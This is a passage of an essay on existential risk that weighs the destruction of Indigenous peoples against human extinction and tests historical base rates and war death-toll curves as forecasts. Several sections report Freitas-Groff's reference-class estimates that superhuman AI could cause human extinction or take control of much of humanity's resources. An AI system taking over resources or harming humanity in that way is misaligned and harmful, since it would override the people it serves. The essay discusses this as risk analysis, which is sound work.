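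Schuster and Woods's count shows that a literature on genocide exists, but finding out how far existential risk scholars use it would require going through their references. The results also vary widely by database. In JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences, Schuster and Woods found 66,809 results for "human extinction" and only 43,926 for "genocide", which would suggest that extinction is the better studied of the two. The complaint that existential risk scholars neglect this literature is strongest for dangers that people might create on purpose, since genocide scholars have much less to offer on dangers such as asteroids. They have spent decades studying why people set out to destroy others and what stops them, and anyone estimating the risk of deliberate omnicide should want to know what they found.

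Part of the disagreement is about tone. In 2002 Bostrom called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and remarked that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Schuster and Woods accept that he isn't denying past suffering, but they object that he uses the graph to make his definition look like a finding.

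They have a point, because a graph of world population shows only how many people are alive. If every Moriori had died, the line would not have visibly changed. Bostrom's remark is true of the graph, but it doesn't settle whether the Moriori suffered an existential catastrophe.

### Whose potential?

Some of the same doubts have come from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they released the first version of *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that nobody can say what threatens humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is, and that a small group has been deciding it for everyone.

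In their revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the best-known definitions of existential catastrophe to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists think it is valuable for people to use technology to become something more than human. Total utilitarians think the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Strong longtermists think that, in some decisions at least, the effects on the far future matter most. Cremer and Kemp point out an odd consequence of Bostrom's definition. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years but made no major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as dying out in a nuclear war would be.

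Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, though the evidence on public opinion is thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry about letting a few people who hold it decide which risks everyone else should take.

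The same problem arises with the end of a people. Someone who measures humanity's potential by the technology it could eventually reach may think the loss of the Beothuk barely reduced it. Others, who think much of our potential lies in the variety of peoples and languages, will see a permanent loss, and may well judge the colonisation of the Americas a drastic one. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle this, because he doesn't specify how much potential has to be lost. Cremer and Kemp criticise all the standard definitions for the same omission.

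Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of whether it would be bad, and both from the question of what kind of society we should want. People with very different values can agree that extinction should be avoided, and they can study its causes without first agreeing on an ideal future. Cremer and Kemp don't conclude that the field should start counting genocides as existential catastrophes. They want to be able to study extinction without adopting the broader idea of what counts as existential that Schuster and Woods want.

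### What only extinction ends

The classic argument for treating extinction as special comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asks us to compare three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which would kill 7.92 billion people in a world of 8 billion. The second war would kill only 80 million more, but Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is much greater. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains why. If the surviving 1 per cent eventually rebuild civilisation, the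 first war interrupts human history, while the second ends it and prevents every later generation from existing.

Parfit was right about what most people think. According to The Psychologist, researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public five versions of his comparison, with 80 per cent dying in the middle outcome. Among those who saw the basic version, fewer than a quarter thought that the step from there to extinction was the greater one. Cremer and Kemp add that answers to such questions depend heavily on the framing. An opinion poll can't prove Parfit's ranking wrong, but the ranking is clearly not widely shared.

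His argument is still a strong reply to the claim that an existential catastrophe has already happened. TallBear can count eight generations since 1862 because some people survived and had descendants. The Moriori and Aboriginal Tasmanians can work on reviving their languages because some of their ancestors survived. After human extinction, nobody could mourn or rebuild, and there would be no outsiders to preserve records and no descendants to find them.

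Putting the destruction of one people in a separate category from existential catastrophe does not deny how grave that destruction is. Bostrom rated genocide as equal to extinction in intensity. Someone can consistently think that genocide is among the worst things people have ever done and that extinction would be worse.

How we classify catastrophes can affect where money goes. Bostrom has warned against spending on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and Cremer and Kemp think he would plausibly describe work on lesser global catastrophes that way. To put extinction ahead of everything else, he needs moral premises beyond the definition of existential catastrophe.

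Parfit's comparison also looks different to a small people, because a catastrophe from which humanity recovered could still end a great many peoples. If the war killed 99 per cent of every group, 20 of the 2,000 registered Moriori would be left, scattered across New Zealand and the Chatham Islands. Humanity might then recover completely with no Moriori in it. When we imagine the survivors rebuilding civilisation to an equivalent level, we assume that they can replace those who died.

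How different extinction is from the destruction of a people depends on why extinction is bad. Mogensen contrasts two explanations in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Some philosophers appeal to the vast number of good lives that people could still live, which would make extinction far worse than any genocide. Others say that we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Peoples and languages are surely valuable too, so on this view extinction would be the greatest example of a kind of loss that has already happened many times.

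The philosopher James Fanciullo argues against counting humanity's existence as valuable beyond the welfare of future people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose work Cremer and Kemp discuss, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. If she is right, the moral difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is much smaller than Parfit thought.

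### A people or the species

Existential catastrophes have been common among individual peoples, though the human species as a whole has never suffered one. Schuster and Woods quote the environmental activist Winona LaDuke, who writes that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. That total may well include nations with living descendants, but even a tenth of it would be more than 200 nations.

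The group whose survival matters could be a people, the human species or something broader. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could survive as posthuman successors even if *Homo sapiens* had disappeared. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro describe Amazonian peoples who regard animal species as peoples with societies of their own, so the relevant "we" includes more than humanity. For a forecast of human extinction, however, the species is the natural choice, because the question is whether any human beings will be left.

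Counting the end of a people as an existential catastrophe doesn't change the forecast for humanity, because renaming a past event provides no evidence about what will happen next. Two historians could agree about every conquest on record and both put the chance of human extinction this century at 1 in 100. If one counts the end of a people as an existential catastrophe and the other counts only the end of humanity, the first will say that such a catastrophe has happened many times and the second that it has never happened. They may also disagree about what deserves attention or money, but that is a dispute about value and definition.

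The term "existential catastrophe" can change meaning partway through an argument. Someone might reason that existential catastrophes are common, that one could kill everyone, and that extinction is therefore fairly likely. The first claim is true only of peoples and the second only of the species, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

The critics also make some claims about probability. Schuster and Woods write that genocides reveal that nothing in the human condition stops people from utterly destroying one another's humanity. This is an argument from human disposition, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what we call the genocides. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to separate the disasters that could lead to extinction from those that could not, since disasters can set off further failures and make one another worse. If so, a forecaster who considers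 only events that could kill everyone directly will underestimate the risk. To test that claim, we would need evidence about how disasters spread.

### Treating a crisis as new

Whyte criticises the word "unprecedented" partly because of how people act when they believe a crisis is unprecedented. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2020) argues that much talk of crisis assumes that the past has few usable lessons, and that time is so short that harm done along the way is unfortunate but acceptable.

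American journalists, scientists and politicians have described the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts as the first of its kind, although the United States has been moving Indigenous peoples off their land since at least the nineteenth century. In the 1950s, the Dalles Dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery, when politicians were citing the urgency of the Cold War to justify such sacrifices. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for surrendering the only way of life that some of them knew.

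In Uganda in the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and the national wildlife authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. Whyte quotes a report that the authority violently drove out residents, including the Indigenous Benet, and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004.

These cases are evidence that people who feel responsible for averting a catastrophe can inflict a smaller one on somebody else. Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk", the chance that measures against a danger will do more harm than good. Unlike human extinction, this has many precedents, since governments have often taken land and suspended rights in emergencies. The cases don't establish that climate change or extinction is a minor danger, and Whyte doesn't say it is.

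### How communities recover

The experience of survivors bears on one part of the risk to humanity. Suppose that a war or pandemic has killed nearly everyone. Whether this turns into an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors manage to do next:

chance of lasting ruin = chance of a near-total disaster × chance that the survivors never recover

If the chance of the disaster is 10 per cent and the chance of failing to recover from it is 20 per cent, the chance of lasting ruin by this route is 2 per cent. Evidence that survivors are better at rebuilding than we thought might halve the chance of failing to recover, which would reduce the chance of lasting ruin to 1 per cent without changing the chance of the disaster itself.

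Whyte says much of people's ability to cope with upheaval comes from kinship, by which he means moral bonds that make them responsible for one another before any emergency begins. He calls this "coordination" and contrasts it with crisis thinking, though he doesn't offer it as a complete solution. TallBear grew up in an extended family that had kept its history from before and after 1862. She warns against defining Indigenous people by their trauma, and says communities have also flourished amid the damage.

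In *After the End*, a University of Oxford podcast series about endings and their aftermath, a health researcher from the Diné (Navajo) and Apache nations says that elders talk about life before the reservations. Younger people, she says, try to bring back what was strongest in it, knowing that they can't return to the way things were. She dislikes the word "resilience", but says that Indigenous peoples have survived every attempt to eradicate them and "will always be here".

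That is admirable as a promise to future generations, but it is less reliable as a forecast, because we can hear about recovery only from communities that recovered, and not from peoples who left no survivors.

Their circumstances also differ from those after a global disaster. Indigenous communities rebuilt in a world that still had working farms, ships and hospitals, even if they had poor access to them, but often under governments that were taking their land and children. Survivors of a global collapse might have no hospitals, but they might also have no government to resist. We therefore can't use the record to estimate the chance of recovery, but we can use it to decide what counts as recovery. As the Moriori case shows, a people's numbers can return long before their language does, so a forecaster who judged humanity's recovery only by its population could miss most of what it had lost.

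## Can past destruction supply a base rate for human extinction?

Human extinction has never happened, and people disagree about how many times it could have. Any base rate therefore has to come from events that resemble extinction in some way. Candidates include the destruction of peoples, the disappearance of other human species, the extinction of animals after humans arrived, and inventions that looked as if they might kill everyone.

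### Why forecasters begin with past cases

People often predict badly when they reason from the details of their own plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another study, people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

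Forecasters call reasoning from the details of the case at hand the "inside view" and reasoning from similar past cases the "outside view". The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate when both were used with equal skill. He adds that most of us have little feel for very small probabilities. We may say "1 per cent" when we mean "unlikely", and we can use a set of past cases to check whether 1 in 100,000 would be closer.

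In an essay on forecasts of AI risk, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that the accuracy of a base rate depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future tosses. An insurer's estimate of car accidents might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough to run a business. Wars and treaties are harder to forecast from past cases, and extinction is harder still.

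### Peoples who met a stronger society

The six peoples described earlier could serve as a reference class. Five have living descendants and the sixth, the Beothuk, may have none, so the rate of complete physical destruction is at most 1 in 6, or 17 per cent. This rate means very little because the six cases are famous, and such cases usually become famous because their outcomes were terrible.

Calculating a base rate would require a list of every people that met a much stronger society, including those whose contact ended in trade, treaties or gradual absorption. Winona LaDuke's figure of more than 2,000 extinct Indigenous nations can't provide a rate without a count of the nations that survived. The compiler would also have to decide what counts as one people. For example, central Mexico had dozens of city-states in 1519, and counting them separately rather than as one people would change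 the rate.

Even a perfect list of past cases would give only the chance that a people dies out once a stronger one has arrived, not the chance that something stronger than all of humanity will arrive. The stronger party also survived in every case, so the frequency with which *everyone* died is zero, however many peoples were destroyed.

Freitas-Groff considered using figures on the "vanishing of indigenous people", such as a projection that 90 per cent of minority languages will die out. He left them out because much of what they measure is absorption or assimilation, so contact between human societies is not among his reference classes. This reason is good for languages, since a language can disappear while its speakers' grandchildren are still alive. It is less convincing for Tasmania or Rēkohu, where most of the people died. Counting deaths could have avoided his objection, but not the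 problem that the conquerors survived.

The outside view can also support opposite forecasts from the same history. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggests that the obvious guide to meeting aliens is "previous examples of contact". Someone asks in reply why we shouldn't instead extrapolate from a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

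### Other human species

*Homo sapiens* once shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, all now extinct. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, think our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. These extinctions look like a better comparison than conquest because whole species disappeared, not just some of the peoples within one.

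The rate depends heavily on which extinctions we count and what we think caused them. If we count only the other human species that our ancestors lived alongside, the rate is 100 per cent, because all of them are extinct. If we suppose that the genus *Homo* has had about 18 other species and that ours wiped out one, the rate is about 6 per cent. But many of those species disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so there is little reason to count them. Climate change could also explain the later extinctions, and the fossil evidence is rarely enough to determine the cause.

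Neanderthals also have descendants. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Extinction here means leaving no descendants, so the Neanderthals did not go extinct, and the most famous case no longer belongs in the class. Some of what happened to them may have resembled what happened to the Taíno, whose descendants also have mixed ancestry.

### Animals after humans arrived

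The animal record is much larger. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, reports that about 34 per cent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. He seems to mean large and medium-sized mammals, since Freitas-Groff gives the same figure for those alone. At the normal rate of roughly one extinction per species per million years, only 4 per cent would have died out in that time. The largest animals fared worst, losing about half of their species after humans reached them.

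Where humans arrived suddenly, in Australia and the Americas, 62 to 80 per cent of the large animals died out, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans or their predecessors. Steinhardt follows a review by the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that humans were the main cause but that a changing climate made the extinctions worse.

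Steinhardt also argues that predators rarely exterminate their prey because they starve when it becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Humans ate many different plants and animals, so they could hunt one species to extinction without going hungry. He concludes that a newcomer is most dangerous to a species when it doesn't depend on that species and the species has had no chance to adapt to it.

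Conquerors' dependence on the people they conquered may help to explain why the Spanish Crown wanted its Mexican subjects alive, while the settlers of Tasmania, who wanted pasture, had little use for the people who lived on it. But dependence is unreliable protection. The Spanish on Hispaniola relied on Taíno labour, and most of the Taíno still died.

How far these extinctions should worry us depends on what we think made humans so destructive. Freitas-Groff wanted to know what usually happens when an unusually intelligent species appears. Since he knew of no other ape that had caused an extinction, he also spread the human total over all the apes:

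- humans alone: 50 per cent of large animal species lost
- divided among eight species of great ape: 6.25 per cent
- divided among 450 species of primate: 0.11 per cent

The lower figures make sense if the danger comes from intelligence in general, because gorillas are intelligent and have not exterminated any species. But including gorillas in the average is a mistake if the danger comes from something only humans have, such as the ability to plan hunts in large groups. Freitas-Groff includes all three figures and acknowledges that humans, the exception, are also the most intelligent species.

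### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff combined these figures with several others to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. He believed nobody had tried this with reference classes before. The table gives his figures for extinction within fifty years of such a system.

| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
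|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction from each | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and so on | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

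Depending on how he combined them, he put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages ranged from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and offers the numbers as a starting point.

The gap between those averages comes mostly from the method of averaging. With the same data and weights, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of his fifty-year figures is 3.75 per cent, while the geometric mean, which he calculated from the odds, is 0.03 per cent. The ordinary mean depends mostly on the highest figures, and the geometric mean is far more sensitive to the lowest. If one class gives 50 per cent and another 0.05 per cent, the ordinary mean is 25 per cent and the geometric mean about 2 per cent. Neither method is the correct way to combine figures from cases as different as mammoths and asteroids.

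He also had to decide how fast an AI would act, because humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large animals. He gave equal weight to two assumptions, and we can't tell from the historical record which is right. One was that within fifty years AI would do as much computing as all those generations of humans had done. The other was that AI would move no faster than a biological species, in which case the extinctions would barely have begun by 2070.

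He gave much higher figures for control, estimating that AGI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent. For this he used a sixth class, governments and corporations, on the theory that large organisations are more intelligent than any individual. His measures included US government spending (44 per cent of GDP), the share of land that humans use, and the share of work that machines could do.

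These percentages are not the chance of a hostile takeover, since a government can spend 44 per cent of GDP without having conquered its citizens. Freitas-Groff points out that AI control of resources could even increase humanity's potential. But the gap between control and extinction matches the history of conquest fairly well. The courts awarded more than 97 per cent of the Moriori's land to other people, but the Moriori still exist. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of power, to lie between his two ranges.

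The exercise dates from 2023, and some of its inputs are now badly out of date. For the class of existing AI systems, he had to extrapolate to 8 billion deaths from at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people, and more plausibly fewer than ten. None of the curves he tried fitted the data. He based much of his estimate of AI's share of the economy on 2017 forecasts of automation. The figures for animals and past inventions are less dated, though they were never precise.

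### How often catastrophes have killed many people

Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people then alive. These included 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Seventeen of the 85 events killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than ten years. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, or about two per century.

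Catastrophes were rarer roughly in proportion to the share of humanity they killed. Events that killed 10 per cent were about a tenth as common as those that killed 1 per cent. That works out at one 10 per cent event every 500 years, or a 5 per cent chance over the next 25 years. Steinhardt personally expected AI to add another 10 percentage points to that chance. Extrapolating from 10 per cent of humanity to everyone is a much bigger step, because no event in the data came close to killing everyone.

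His count includes almost none of the cases in which a people was destroyed. He left out genocides as a category because many took place during wars, and he would have counted their victims twice. His threshold of 0.1 per cent of the world's population also excludes most of them. In 1904 that was about 1.6 million people, some 16 times the number of Herero and Nama combined, so a small people could die out completely without appearing in his data. The population collapse in the Americas was certainly large enough, but it took a century. As a whole, that is too slow for the stricter list, though a single epidemic within it might qualify.

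The older records may also be incomplete. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and Steinhardt suspects that this is because people kept better records. The rise includes famines, which should have become rarer as farming improved. If he is right, the true rate for earlier centuries was higher than the one he could measure. Since about 1960 there have been very few catastrophes of this size, and nobody knows how long that will last.

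### When the count is zero

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero. Taken literally, this can't work, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who started there would still put the probability of extinction at zero after missiles had been launched.

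Statisticians deal with this by starting from a spread of possible rates and letting the record rule some of them out. For the class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff started with a spread known as Beta(0.5, 0.5). In effect, he assumed that he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. If *n* inventions then come along and none causes extinction, there has been half an extinction in *n* + 1 trials:

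estimated chance of extinction per trial = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With 7 trials, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25 per cent. With 80 trials it is 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6 per cent.

Both numbers are close to estimates that Freitas-Groff drew from the history of technology. He searched a list of historic inventions for those that someone at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. Counting each invention separately gave about 80. Grouping similar ones together gave 9 categories and an estimate of 5 per cent. He also worked out what share of today's emerging technologies seem to threaten extinction and applied that share to the past, which gave a count of about 7. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, even though all three counts describe humanity surviving the same inventions.

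The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Before any trials, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that a threatening invention will kill everyone, which is implausible for gunpowder. Treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start changes the formula to 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) and raises the estimate after 7 trials from 6.25 to 11 per cent. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his own results as a rough upper limit, since they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have existed.

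Surviving a few inventions also rules out very little. If each invention had a 48 per cent chance of causing human extinction, humanity would still survive seven of them about 1 time in 100. For 80 inventions, a 5.6 per cent chance of extinction per invention would give the same 1-in-100 chance of survival.

If we added conquests to the trials, counting each of LaDuke's 2,000 nations as one occasion on which people destroyed a people and humanity survived, the formula would give 0.5 ÷ 2,001, or about 1 in 4,000. We would learn very little from this figure about the risk from people capable of causing human extinction, because none of these conquerors could have killed everyone on earth even by trying.

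Nuclear weapons are a better candidate for a trial, but that trial isn't over, because the weapons still exist. Humanity has survived them since 1945, but anyone who records this as a survival has to say how many years must pass before an invention counts as safe.

### What survivors can see

Another reason to be careful with a count of zero is the observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone who looks back on history will therefore find no human extinction, whether they live in a very dangerous world or a safe one.

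This problem affects the record of destroyed peoples less, because a historian's own existence doesn't guarantee that the count of such peoples will be zero. Outsiders, or a few survivors from the group, can record even the worst outcome. Colonists in St John's recorded Shanawdithit's death, and the Moriori elders listed their own dead by name. Historians will still miss small peoples who disappeared before anyone recorded them.

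Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a way to test how misleading humanity's survival might be as evidence about natural dangers. They began with the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the annual chance of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is about *e*^(−*μt*). With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably below that too, though this is less certain. The tighter limit of 1 in 870,000, mentioned earlier, is based on the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed.

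They then considered the objection that only a species with a long history could ask the question. Suppose a species like ours needs a very long time to develop language, writing and the ability to date fossils. Anyone able to do the calculation would then find a long record of survival, even if most such species had died out early.

In the simplest model, a species has the same small chance of developing science every year. Even if that chance is extremely small, the upper limits rise by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely, most species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would look back on a shorter history than ours.

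This reasoning fails if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, because then every surviving species would have a long record, however high the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

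Extinction rates in other species provide a check that doesn't depend on our own luck in surviving. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. A narrow escape in the past would be more worrying, and Steinhardt lists a 97 per cent fall in the human population around the time of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call that theory controversial and cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

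All of this applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Our ancestors survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, but they never faced nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, but it would have to be much smaller to bring the risk under the limit.

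Violence between people is much older than nuclear weapons, so in a sense the long record covers it. We can be confident from that record that people with spears will not wipe out humanity, but we can't use it to predict what people might do with weapons their ancestors never had.

The history of conquest shows that a long safe record can be a poor guide to future risk. In 1790 the Moriori had lived on Rēkohu for about three centuries without an invasion from overseas. A Moriori forecaster who treated each year as a trial would have put the annual risk at about 1 in 600 (0.5 ÷ 301). The first European ship arrived in 1791, and 44 years later another ship brought the invaders. The forecaster's arithmetic would have been correct, but the record came from a period without European ships. We chose this example because we know how it ended, and many other peoples had long safe records that continued,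 so it doesn't show how often such records fail.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which two people can keep exchanging reference classes indefinitely because neither accepts the other's. His example is a dispute about whether AI that improves itself could transform the world very quickly. One person compared this belief to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared the change to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected the economy to start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a reference class, he would use the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that predictions of more of the same will look foolish.

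His main complaint is that people use the outside view to end an argument. They choose a class of past cases, take their answer from it, and treat any further discussion of causes as special pleading. He accepts the outside view for the students' essays, where there are many past cases, all about as similar to the next essay as they are to each other. Hanson, whose work the post criticises, replied that he had kept engaging with the arguments for years and could hardly be accused of halting the conversation.

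The destruction of peoples fails Yudkowsky's test because the conquests of Hispaniola and Rēkohu, though very different, have far more in common with each other than either has with the death of 8 billion people. In both, invaders came from elsewhere, took the land and lived on it afterwards.

Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should be a starting point for discussion. He finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. Comparing the results also shows which class someone needs to reach a high or low number. His fifty-year figures for extinction reach one half only when he uses large animals that humans wiped out or car models that manufacturers had to recall. He doesn't find product defects very informative, and a recall is much less serious than a catastrophe.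 So a person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is most likely relying on the animals, or on arguments that don't come from reference classes.

The last of those points is the most useful. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 excludes very little that people seriously believe. But once the two sides know that the high figures come from mammoth extinctions and the low ones from asteroid impacts, they can argue about whether a future AI would be more like human hunters or an asteroid.

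Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the risk of extinction from AI is worth putting a number on. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's argument that apparently unique events usually belong to some class of similar events. Greece leaving the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They reply that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative insights, but think governments should not base policy on numerical estimates of the risk.

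A government couldn't justify an expensive policy by pointing to the extinction of the giant sloth. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk of human extinction still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nothing can be done about it.

People who expect humanity's next great danger to resemble what settlers did to Aboriginal Tasmanians will start from a high estimate of extinction risk, while people who expect it to resemble gunpowder will start from a low one. Counting more conquests won't settle their disagreement, because a base rate is useful only once they agree on what the danger will be like.

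## Can the death tolls of wars and genocides be extrapolated to everyone?

Wars have killed anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of people, but never everyone. If larger death tolls become rarer in a regular way, we could measure the pattern and extend it to a death toll of 8 billion. This method would use the size of every recorded event, not just how often the worst outcome occurred. It still depends on which events we choose as the reference class, and it also assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the deadliest event so far.

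### Extending a curve

The method starts with a list of death tolls. For each toll, we calculate the share of events that killed at least that many people. We then fit a distribution, which means finding a formula that reproduces those shares, and apply it to death tolls larger than any on the list. The tail of the distribution is the part that covers the rarest and most severe events.

The usual formula for wars is a power law:

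P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*a*

The left-hand side is the chance that an event kills at least *x* people, and *m* is the smallest death toll for which the pattern holds. The exponent *a* sets how quickly larger events become rarer. Events that kill ten times as many people are a tenth as common if *a* is 1, and a hundredth as common if *a* is 2.

Suppose an event kills at least 3 per cent of humanity, as the Second World War did. Under this formula, the chance that it kills everyone is 0.03^*a*:

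| Exponent *a* | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.09% |

The highest of these figures is nearly 200 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on an exponent that researchers have to estimate from a few very large events.

The catastrophes that Steinhardt collected in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* have an exponent of about 1, meaning that events killing ten times as large a share of people are about a tenth as frequent. He didn't extend this pattern to extinction, but if it held, his rate of one catastrophe killing 10 per cent of people every 500 years would mean one extinction every 5,000 years. Humans would then have had about a 4 in a billion billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. The pattern therefore can't have held all the way to extinction for most of human history. Either death tolls near 100 per cent are much rarer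 than the pattern implies, or such large disasters have become possible only recently.

Anyone who extends a power law assumes that the largest events come about in much the same way as the smaller ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes the implication for wars, which is that there is no fundamental statistical difference between the rare catastrophic ones and the common, less severe ones. That may be true of wars that kill 10,000 people and wars that kill 10 million, but it is disputed whether it is also true of a war that kills everyone.

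### Two thousand years of conflict

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses 565 conflicts that each killed at least 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. It also includes some mass killings by governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's.

For part of the analysis, they scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, may have killed 13 million of the 240 million people then alive, equivalent to about 390 million of 7.2 billion. They warn that the true figure could be a tenth of that.

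They then fitted a more flexible formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, to conflicts above a high threshold. If *w* is the number of deaths beyond the threshold, then:

P(*W* ≥ *w*) = (1 + *ξw* ÷ *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ*, the shape, sets how thick the tail is. If *ξ* is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with exponent 1/*ξ*. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, before any conversion, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that *ξ* is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about 0.67. At that exponent, an event that kills at least 3 per cent of humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

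With an exponent below 1, the average death toll is infinite, because sooner or later one event kills more people than all the earlier ones combined. Taken literally, this would make human extinction a matter of time, a conclusion Cirillo and Taleb reject because a war can't kill more people than exist.

Cirillo and Taleb's solution was to stretch the death-toll scale so that the whole world population lies at infinity, fit the curve on the stretched scale, and convert the results back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, this gives an average death toll of about 37 million, compared with 18 million in the historical data. They think the historical average is misleading because it leaves out very large wars that could happen but haven't yet.

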